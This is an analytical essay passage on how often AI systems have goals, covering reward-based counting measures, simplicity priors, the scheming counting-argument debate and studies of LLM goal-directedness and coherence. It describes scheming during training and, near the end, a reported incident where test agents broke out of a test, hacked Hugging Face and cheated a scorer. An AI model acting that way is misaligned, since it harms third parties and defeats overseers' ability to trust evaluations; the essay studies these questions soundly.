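If cell 1 has the highest reward, the robot should stay there, and it should move left from cell 2. In cell 3, the best move depends on the rewards. Writing r1, r2 and r3 for the rewards of the three cells, staying is worth 10 × r3 and walking to cell 1 is worth r2 + 9 × r1. Staying is better only if r3 is more than nine tenths of the way up from r2 to r1. The chance that the rewards have the order r1, r3, r2 from highest to lowest is 1/6, and the chance that r3 then falls in the top tenth of the gap is 1/10, so LLR has probability 1/60. Cell 1 has the highest reward with probability 1/3, which leaves 19/60 for LLL. If cell 3 has the highest reward, the results are the mirror image.

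| Policies | What they do | Probability of each under random rewards | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL, RRR | go to one end and stay | 19/60 | 2.53 |
| RLL, RRL | go back and forth between the middle and one end | 10/60 | 1.33 |
| LLR, LRR | stay at whichever end they reach | 1/60 | 0.13 |
| LRL, RLR | stay at one end if already there, otherwise go back and forth between the other two cells | 0 | 0 |

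LLR scores badly because it stays in cell 3 when a short walk would usually lead somewhere better, so it suits few rewards. If the discount were 0, only the next reward would matter, so the walk would never be worth giving up immediate reward, and the first six policies would all score 1.33. Xu and Rivera argue loosely that short-sighted policies tend to score low, and LLR's score at a discount of 0.9 fits that argument.

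The average of G over all eight policies is 1 because the probabilities in the numerator must add up to 1 in any world. G can rank policies, but its average over all of them can't show whether goals are common or rare.

Xu and Rivera attach rewards to transitions, meaning moves from one state to another, and this changes which agents qualify. LRL is optimal if each of its three moves has a reward of 1 and every other move has a reward of 0, so its score under random transition rewards is above 0.

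### Sparse rewards

A reward function that needs a separate number for every transition may be no more informative than a list of what the policy does. Xu and Rivera therefore propose a variant that rewards only some transitions, chosen at random. They treat sparseness as a kind of simplicity, and expect policies that suit sparse rewards to be far-sighted, because the robot has to travel to reach a reward. One can compare sparse rewards with random policies or with ordinary random rewards. Xu and Rivera also allow for policies that are only nearly optimal, since no real agent is perfect.

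The variant can change which policies look most goal-directed. Xu and Rivera draw rewards between −1 and 1, so some rewards are penalties. Suppose exactly one of the three cells has a reward drawn this way, and ties are broken at random. A penalty on the middle cell makes LLR and LRR optimal, because both keep away from it. The probability of LLR then rises from 1/60 under ordinary random rewards to 1/12, while that of LLL falls from 19/60 to 1/4. If the score is the probability under sparse rewards divided by the probability under ordinary random rewards, LLR gets 5 and LLL gets 0.79. LLR and its mirror image, LRR, looked the least goal-directed of the six policies that scored above 0, and now they look the most goal-directed.

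That isn't absurd, since avoiding the middle is a simple goal. But the ranking depends on whether penalties count as goals. If a single-cell reward had to be positive, LLR would score 0.

### Ten states and four actions

Calculating G directly is impractical in larger worlds. With ten states and four actions there are already 4^10 policies, about a million, and far too many reward functions to check. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources to estimate the probability p that a policy came from random rewards. By Bayes's rule, G = p / (1 − p). For LLL, a perfect classifier would give p = 0.72, and 0.72 / 0.28 is about 2.5.

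They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with ten states, four actions and a discount of 0.9. In each state, each action always led to the same next state, and at least one action left the system where it was. In half of the problems they calculated an optimal policy for rewards on a random number of transitions, and in the other half they chose a policy at random.

The classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy stayed put. Policies with higher scores stayed put less often and passed through states from which they could reach more places. The pattern is weaker in the three-cell case, where the average G is 1.33 for the two policies that never stay in a cell, 1.27 for the four that stay in one, and 0.13 for the two that stay in both end cells.

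Their classifiers could not reliably tell sparse rewards from ordinary random ones in these problems, so their idea that sparse rewards indicate a more goal-directed policy remains largely untested there.

The clues may also depend on the type of problem. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for problems with less structure and found the optimal policy for each. The policies were spread out almost evenly, and the most common one appeared only one to three times. In such problems, it would be very hard to tell an optimal policy from a random one.

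That result is weaker than it looks. If these problems also had ten states and four actions, 10,000 draws could cover at most 1 per cent of the possible policies. Even if nine tenths of the policies were never optimal and the rest were equally likely, the most common policy would usually turn up only about three times. So the result is compatible with every policy scoring near 1, but also with a tenth of them scoring 10 and the rest 0.

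They also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some versions further on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of maths problems, and others on one random token from each sequence. They then trained a classifier to tell these apart from activity inside the network. On versions trained with a different set of maths problems, the classifier rated those trained on one token per sequence as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all tokens.

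This is evidence that the amount of feedback affects a model's internals, but it is much less clear that the effect has anything to do with goals. A model that learned from one token at a time was still learning to predict text, and nobody had separately checked which versions were more goal-directed.

### Whether a count is evidence

Even an exact share of possible policies helps predict real systems only if there is some reason to think that real systems resemble a random draw from those policies. The best-known dispute about this concerns scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims during training to gain power later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting scheming. On this argument, a great many goals would lead a system to scheme and so do well in training, while a system that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There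 are in this sense more schemers, so training is likely to produce one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign sums to pairs. Researchers trained a neural network to add using 992 of the pairs. Almost every assignment that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, so by the counting argument the network should have learned nothing useful about addition. But it did well on pairs it hadn't seen.

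The useless networks do exist, although ordinary training doesn't lead to them. Other researchers found some by rewarding networks for failing on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance elsewhere.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when one has no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. But it gives contradictory answers when one divides up the outcomes differently.

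Bertrand's paradox, which *counting arguments in ai safety* uses to make the same point, is the standard example. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until one specifies how to choose the line. If one picks the line's two ends at random on the edge, the chance is 1/3. If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, the chance is 1/2. If one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

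The same is true of the eight policies in the three cells. If someone draws policies with equal probability, the chance of getting one that suits a positive reward on a single cell is 4/8, or 0.5. If they instead draw a reward and take its optimal policy, the chance is 58/60, or 0.97. The second method assumes from the start that every system is optimal for some reward, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them count as having goals.

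Belrose and Pope raise a related objection. They argue that drawing goals at random makes sense only if a system has something like a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that the goal comes first and explains the behaviour. They think training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because a network that specialises in one task does better than one that can be given any goal. On their view, behaviour comes first, and people then describe some of it as pursuing a goal. Belrose later commented that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. Their objection is therefore to a way of estimating the fraction, and it doesn't show that the fraction is small.

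### Replies to the objection

Some readers replied that the parody should count settings of a network's weights rather than behaviours. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the network responds. Many different settings can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose the robot in the three cells has only two adjustable numbers, w and b. It labels the cells −1, 0 and 1, and moves right whenever w × label + b is greater than 0. If w and b are random numbers between −1 and 1, LLL and RRR each come up a quarter of the time. The four policies that change direction once, such as RLL, each come up an eighth of the time, and LRL and RLR never do. The chance of getting a policy that suits a positive reward on one cell is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 when all eight policies are equally likely.

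In a row of ten cells, with labels spaced evenly from −1 to 1, the chance is still 0.75, whereas counting policies equally gave about 0.01. So a count of behaviours can be very misleading about what a particular kind of machine will do, even when its settings are random.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, study this kind of weighting in real networks. They start from a trained network and estimate what share of all random parameter settings lies in the surrounding region where behaviour stays almost the same. Networks that had merely memorised their data occupied smaller regions than networks that coped well with new examples. This is consistent with the idea that simple behaviours occupy larger regions, and that training tends to find those behaviours. They think the strongest version of this idea, that training picks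 at random from all the settings that fit the data without favouring any, is probably false for real networks.

Another reply is that the weighting hardly matters for some conclusions. A commenter under *counting arguments in ai safety* argued that goals friendly to humans would be a tiny share of almost any reasonable collection of goals, unless someone had built friendliness into the weighting. The post's writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that perhaps very few of the sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution selects for them.

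The commenter has a point about very specific goals, since a goal drawn at random is unlikely to fall within a small set, and anyone who expects otherwise needs a reason. But weakly having a goal covers any goal at all, so the same argument doesn't apply. In the row of ten cells, changing only the weighting raised the share of policies that meet even a stricter standard from 0.01 to 0.75, so no conclusion here holds under every reasonable weighting.

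The post also disputes Belrose and Pope's claim that counting provides no evidence, arguing that it provides some, but less the further the count is from how people train systems. That seems right. If someone knew only that a robot ran on w and b, 0.75 would be a sensible starting estimate, but not after they learned that its maker had tuned w and b for a purpose.

### Weighting by simplicity

A common alternative to equal weights is to give more weight to whatever has a shorter description. Orseau and colleagues weighted goals this way. MacDermott and colleagues call their weighting a Solomonoff prior, which roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to write it as a program. This kind of weighting gives little weight to Shah's contrived utility functions, because describing one takes about as long as describing the policy it copies.

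Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, turned this into a score for a single policy. In Xu and Rivera's account of it, one looks for the goal and the model of the world that make the following difference as large as possible:

g = length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the policy does − length of the description of the goal and the world.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe a goal and its world, and at least 400 to write any program that does as well as a certain policy. The policy's score is the difference, at least 300, because the goal is a much shorter account of the policy than any program that could match it. For the utility function Shah would write for a twitching robot, the two lengths are about the same, so the score is near 0. A policy of random moves also scores near 0. AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing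 power, has an infinite score.

Finding g requires going through all possible goals and programs, which is impossible in practice. A researcher could estimate g for a few candidate goals, but wouldn't know whether a better goal existed.

How simple a policy is also depends on the language used to describe it. Suppose a policy's weight in the three-cell example halves each time it changes direction from one cell to the next. LLL and RRR then have weight 1, the four policies with one change have 1/2, and LRL and RLR have 1/4. The policies that suit a positive reward on one cell have 3 of the total weight of 4.5, or 0.67. But in a language where "alternate" is the shortest instruction, a policy's weight might halve each time it *repeats* a direction. The policies that suit a positive reward on one cell would then have 1.5 of the 4.5, or 0.33.

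| Weighting of the eight policies | Share that suits some reward that differs between cells | Share that suits a positive reward on one cell |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| By random settings of w and b | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Halved for each change of direction | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Halved for each repeated direction | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| By random rewards | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The choice of language matters less for very long descriptions, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. It still matters for eight three-letter policies, because the translation program would be longer than any description it translated.

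Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training is supposed to favour it. Simplicity could mean the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Belrose accepts that neural networks are biased towards simple behaviour in some sense, but would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with the shortest possible program. Belrose and Pope point out that if a good language is one that gives short descriptions to likely things, then it is circular to say that a system is likely because it is simple. Avoiding this circularity requires measuring what training favours, as Scherlis and Belrose began to do with their regions.

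### From possible policies to built systems

People don't build AI systems by drawing policies or weight settings at random, so the share of random settings that weakly have goals might be very different from the share of trained ones. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that a random setting would behave almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at about one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. The chance of drawing a model that predicts text equally well could be higher, because many other settings might be just as good.

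The relation between the two shares can be written down. Among possible policies, let the odds be the number that weakly have goals divided by the number that don't. Then

odds among built systems = odds among possible policies × k,

where k is how many times more likely people are to build a given policy if it weakly has a goal.

In the row of ten cells, we can say that a policy weakly has a goal if it suits a positive reward on one cell. The odds among possible policies are then 11 to 1,013, and builders' preference for goals multiplies these odds by k. If k is 1, builders ignore goals, and about 1 per cent of the robots they build have them. The share rises to 52 per cent if k is 100 and 92 per cent if k is 1,000. A builder who only wants robots that fetch things from a particular cell will never choose the other 1,013 policies, so the share is 100 per cent. A builder who wants robots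 to twitch in a shop window might avoid all 11 policies that have goals, which would make the share 0.

These values of k are invented, but they cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 while the count of possible policies stays the same. k depends on what developers have reason to build and on what their training methods produce. We can learn something about both by testing the systems they have already built.

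## What tests of existing systems have found

No published study seems to have measured what fraction of existing things weakly have goals. Researchers have instead tested particular systems, usually a few language models at a time, to see how well or how consistently each one pursues a goal. The results can help with a count by giving some idea of which systems meet the weak condition and which come close to the strong one. But a system may fail a test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system that passes may have got its goal from instructions the researcher gave it just before the test.

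### People and animals

Some evidence comes from nature and doesn't depend on anyone's instructions. Humans, and perhaps some animals, are the only general intelligences anyone has observed, and they seem quite goal-directed. When Shah asked whether people will build goal-directed systems, he considered this a reason to expect intelligent machines to be goal-directed too. He thought it a weak reason, because it is a correlation between general intelligence and goal-directedness in a sample of one.

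Including animals might make the sample larger. Octopuses, for example, are intelligent despite having nervous systems and an evolutionary history very different from ours. But evolution produced both octopuses and people, through what Shah called a relatively stupid blind search over a large space, and engineers can develop AI in other ways. The evidence made him warier of building AI by evolutionary search, but not much more confident that every good AI system must have goals.

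This evidence is about weak goals at least as much as strong ones, and the goals are the animals' own. But data on even a thousand species would mostly help predict what evolution produces.

### Ranking sixty things by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, doubted that more intelligent things pursue their goals more consistently. To test this, he recruited fourteen scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. (One person both listed organisms and ranked intelligence.) Nobody ranked the entities by both qualities, and he didn't tell them what he expected to find.

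He explained coherence to the raters in several ways. He asked how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

In the averaged rankings, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those that the other group considered less coherent. This held among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. The raters also judged the models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

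These rankings concern the strong condition. Someone who wants to lose weight and also wants cake may rank low for coherence, but plainly has drives. The survey also can't yield a fraction, because one of the 60 entities would come last whether all of them or none of them weakly had goals.

Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment and reported that the raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. He suspected that they had understood the question differently. By Shah's construction, the part about a single utility function has the same answer for everything if read literally. The raters must have considered only goals that seemed reasonable to them, and they may have disagreed about which goals were reasonable.

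He also suggested a less interesting explanation for the trend, which the survey does not rule out. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do and may mistake a plan they can't follow for incoherence.

Even if the trend is real, more intelligent things could still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An animal that applies 80 per cent of its 10 units of capability has 8 units of effect, while a company that applies only 5 per cent of its 1,000 units has 50. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues for similar reasons that it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is.

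### Goals that come from a prompt

In 2021, Shah doubted that GPT-3, a model whose main skill was continuing a piece of text, cares about things. Researchers have since tested models that follow instructions and take many actions in a row, so his doubt doesn't automatically apply to them. In most of these tests, the researcher states the goal in the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds.

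Most tests of language models measure something like the pursuit of a goal given in the prompt. That is enough for the weak condition if we count the model and its prompt as one system. If we count the model alone, we need to know whether it has anything like a goal that it would have whatever the prompt. A taxi driver, for example, heads for the station because a passenger asked to go there, but would want the fare whatever the destination.

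### Effort and ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how hard models try, separately from how capable they are. Shah was one of the researchers. They define a model's goal-directedness on a task as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

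In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of the three, four or five blocks available. It can measure a block, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The model is told about this error and that it can measure again. To find out how accurately it measures, Everitt and colleagues separately ask it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

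The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers that average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A less capable model that could average only 16, and does, scores 1 despite building lower towers, because it is doing as well as it can.

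Three other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model had to say how to divide them. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the simulated environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and occasionally showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third was the same as the second but also included the noisy measurements.

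Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short of it on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when they needed the heights to build something than when measuring was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Three of its readings were over 10 centimetres, which is more than the height of any block in the experiment.

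The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable feature of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it up to its full ability.

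A score clearly below 1 is evidence that a model doesn't strongly have the goal in its prompt. A score clearly above 0 means the model gets the result more often than chance would, which is some evidence that it weakly has that goal. This isn't proof, because a learned habit of measuring and stacking could also beat chance without the model taking the tower's height into account.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only goals stated in the prompt, and that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring carefully. A model with a score of 0.75 might therefore have one weak drive, or two strong drives that conflict. The coherence force would have more to act on in the second case.

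The researchers also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, and a model's results for any task it failed to understand. That makes sense for measuring effort, since a model can't try to do something it hasn't understood. But anyone counting weak goals would still have to classify those models. The researchers also tested models that reason at length before acting, but left them out of the main results because they often invented replies from the environment.

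### Finding the way through a grid

A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it acts. The researchers gave the model text maps of square grids and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They made 300 grids, ranging from 7 to 15 cells across and from open floors to mazes. They let the model try each grid ten times and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

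In one set of results, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Every move was optimal on grids without walls, compared with about two thirds in mazes. The decline looks like a limit on the model's competence, since there is no obvious reason why its goal would be weaker in a maze.

The researchers also rotated the grids, reflected them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. A model that just tended to move right and down would have done badly on many of the altered grids, so the tested model's behaviour depended on where the goal was. This is fairly good evidence that the model, with its prompt, meets the weak condition.

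Three further experiments used a key. When the model needed the key to unlock a door on the way to the goal, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In the last experiment, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71 per cent against 76).

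The model's attraction to the key is the most interesting of these results for this question, because the prompt gave it no reason to collect a useless key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model at least sometimes had a drive that came from its training and slightly interfered with the goal it had been set. That is close to the conflict Grace imagined in her twitching machine. But the model may instead have misunderstood the rules and gone to the key because it expected the key to help.

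To distinguish mistaken beliefs from missing goals, the researchers trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly. It usually located the model and the goal to within a cell or two, but was poor at finding walls.

They then checked the model's mistakes against the reconstructed maps. If the model's internal map puts the goal two columns too far to the left, a wasted move to the left is consistent with that map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one.

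That figure is less impressive than it sounds. When a goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to it, so a random move would often count as correct even if the map were wrong. The model's moves also fitted the real maps better than the reconstructed ones, averaging about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent across grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to blurry reconstructions, and the fit improved when they allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal.

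The model's activity also carried some information about its plans. Using activity from after the model had reasoned but before it moved, a decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, a decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

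So the model represents the goal's position internally, which is relevant if having a goal means storing one. It is less clear that the model uses this representation. When the researchers altered the model's activity in a single layer, its choices didn't change; they changed only when every layer was altered at once.

### Preferences without a task

Shah's doubt about GPT-3 concerned what the model itself cares about, and asking a model which outcomes it prefers seems a more direct test of that than giving it a task. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from language models, calculates utilities from them, and concludes that the models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond parroting biases in their training. If this is right, it bears on both conditions, because the preferences don't come from an assigned task and are consistent enough for a utility function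 to describe them.

Consistency across many outcomes is unlikely to be luck. If a model chooses at random between each pair of three outcomes, six of the eight possible sets of answers fit a ranking, so it will look consistent three times in four. With five outcomes, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, and with ten, to about one in ten million.

However, a program that always picks whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent too. Like Shah's letter-A agent, it wouldn't care about the outcomes. People can also sincerely say they prefer exercise to television and then watch television every evening. A model's answers count towards the weak condition only if the same preferences influence what it does. *Utility Engineering* rightly distinguishes whether models maximise their utilities from whether their preferences are coherent.

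Other evidence suggests that models' answers about themselves can be unstable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it responded differently almost every time. This doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering* outright, since a model could answer one kind of question consistently and another erratically. But it makes inferring a settled value from a single answer risky.

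### Scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues studied whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. The unstable answers were a small part of that study. Alongside their own experiments, they included the rankings from the 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein, who was one of the researchers.

They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

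error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose we ask three imaginary models the same multiple-choice question many times, and the right answer is A. The table uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability of each option and its correct value, which is 1 for A and 0 for the others. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure but found much the same pattern with the Brier score.

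| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A 99 times in 100, otherwise B | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tests included questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, programming problems in which the model acts as an agent, and questions about the model's inclinations, such as whether it would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

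Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter responses to the *same* question, and the longer ones were much more erratic, even though they were correct about as often.

Their results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks came closer to the right point on average, but their variance fell more slowly than their bias.

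Averaging several answers lowers error-incoherence because it reduces variance without affecting bias. If the second model in the table averaged its answers in groups of four, its variance would fall from 0.67 to 0.17 and its error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.33. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern with o4-mini, but they note that an agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't go back and take its first action again.

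They concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent rather than directed at any stable goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure can't support this conclusion. A model with a tiny error may have very high error-incoherence, like the third model in the table, while a rock has none because it always does the same thing. It also argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they weren't capable enough, so their bias isn't evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

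Someone replying on the researchers' behalf accepted some of this, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. They proposed the more exact phrase "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

The critique seems right about the conclusion, but the finding about longer tasks still holds, and the critique accepts it. That finding matters for the strong condition, because a system whose results vary more between attempts is pursuing the assigned outcome less consistently. It matters little for the weak condition, because the second model in the table might be trying to answer correctly every time and guessing when it gets stuck.

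The measure would also misclassify a system that picked a new goal in each run and pursued it relentlessly until the run ended. Its behaviour would vary enormously between runs, though it would strongly have a goal within each one. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with one another, which the reply acknowledged the study hadn't done.

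One commenter on the critique distinguished two things that people call coherence. *Relative* coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements could achieve. *Absolute* coherence is the ability to make many parts work together at all. Relative coherence can fall as absolute coherence rises. For example, a baby has only a handful of possible actions, and most of them help get it fed or put to bed, while an adult can organise far more actions but may leave far more opportunities unused.

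This may explain why Sohl-Dickstein's raters ranked clever things low for coherence, while other people expect intelligence to make agents more coherent. It also clarifies that Grace's force would act on relative coherence. A highly capable system with low relative coherence would therefore weakly have goals and could become much more consistent, but it would not necessarily tend to do so.

### Agents in the July 2026 incident

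In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the limits of the test and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary that the agents had worked for days to get the test's scorer to accept results they had obtained by cheating.

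The agents presumably got the aim of scoring well from the test, but it is hard to believe that anyone told them to cheat. They worked towards one result for days, in cooperation with others, which is much closer to strongly having a goal than anything in the block-stacking experiments. This also shows that an average tendency towards erratic behaviour may be a poor guide to a particular case.

The incident is much less useful for estimating what fraction of agents weakly have goals. It became public because the agents broke into another company, and agents that abandon a task don't make news. Greenblatt put the number of agents at about 1,200, but they shared messages and may have been copies of very few models, so we could count them as 1,200 systems with goals or as one or two.

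### How far these tests narrow the fraction

Suppose, generously, that all eight models Everitt and colleagues tested weakly have goals when a prompt gives them one. If a fraction f of all such models did, the chance that eight picked at random would all qualify is f^8. That chance is below 5 per cent when f is less than about 0.69, so by the usual statistical standard, eight out of eight would rule out any smaller fraction.

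But the eight models came from three companies, and models from one company share much of their training. If we treat each company's models as a single case, the chance is f^3, and the lower limit drops to about 0.37. The researchers also chose prominent language models instead of picking at random, so neither limit applies to spam filters, expert systems or the many other programs that people use.

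Both limits also concern models that have been given a goal. For models without one, the evidence consists of stated preferences, which may not match how the models act, and one model's tendency to move toward a useless key. A simple way to extend this evidence would be to remove the goal square from Arghal and colleagues' grids, leave the key, and tell the model only how to move. If the model went to the key more often than a random walker would, with the key in many different places, the prompt would be a much less likely source of that tendency.

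## Estimating how often weak goals become strong ones

If weak goals almost never become strong, almost no systems will pursue outcomes consistently and effectively, even if every system has some drive. Grace thinks weak goals tend to grow stronger, because an inconsistent agent loses things it wants and so has an incentive to become more consistent.

### Three routes to consistency

Grace describes three ways the incentive could have an effect. An agent may reform its own conflicting preferences, its makers may make it more consistent (either by design or by keeping the versions that do best), or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. None of these requires anyone to know decision theory. Grace worked out only the first. She expected the other two to be similar but hadn't thought them through.

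Her purchasing program, Assistant-Bot, could improve in any of these ways. It pays $2 a week to add morning classes to a $5 gym membership, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. Suppose it values the classes at v dollars a week. The upgrade is worth taking only if v is at least 2. The discount means giving up the classes and all other daytime access, so it is worth taking only if v is at most 1. No value of v fits both choices.

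If the program settled on $1.50, it would refuse the upgrade and keep the basic membership for $5. If it settled on $3, it would take the upgrade, refuse the discount, and pay $7 for a membership with classes. Either way, it would no longer waste $52 a year by paying $6 for less than $5 would have bought.

The program might detect this waste and correct itself. The developer might retrain it after the user complains. Or users might switch to a rival program, leaving Assistant-Bot just as muddled but with fewer copies in use.

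Makers may also want to change an agent that has no internal conflict. Grace imagines one that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. These preferences are odd but consistent, so the agent has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better. AI Impacts doubts that coherence is a separate motive in cases like this, because the owner mostly wants the agent to share the owner's preferences. An owner with incoherent preferences might well pass them on to the agent.

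### When an agent would reform itself

AI Impacts lists four conditions that must roughly hold before an agent reforms without outside help:

1. It can detect the inconsistency. This may be hard if the inconsistency is a logical relation among all its preferences.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make fixing it a priority.
3. The prospect of loss moves it to become consistent. It might instead decide that losing money is good, since every exchange that led to the loss was good.
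4. It is able to change its own preferences.

Assistant-Bot could easily fail all four. It may keep no record to compare the upgrade with the discount, a dollar a week may be too little to bother with, it may count each deal as a success, and most programs can't rewrite themselves.

If each of the four conditions has a 0.8 chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance of self-reform is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. If each chance is 0.5, the result is about 0.06. These figures are invented, but they show that four moderately likely conditions can be unlikely to all hold. They also cover only one conflict, and a program that has resolved its conflict about gym spending may still be inconsistent about everything else.

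The third condition also raises a philosophical difficulty. The fruit trader can't become consistent without giving up one of the circular preferences, but by the trader's present standards each swap was an improvement. Grace says in a footnote that it isn't clear to her whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that such creatures often do in practice.

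AI Impacts concludes that there is generally an incentive for coherence, but that it may be "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

### From consistency to goal-directed behaviour

An agent can become consistent without becoming goal-directed, since even a twitching robot counts as consistent under Shah's construction. Grace thinks the two usually go together, mainly because inconsistency wastes effort. Her example is two people who want to go to different places and take turns driving. If one drives north for six hours at 50 miles an hour and the other drives south for four hours at the same speed, they finish 100 miles north of where they started. Either of them alone would have covered 500 miles in the same time.

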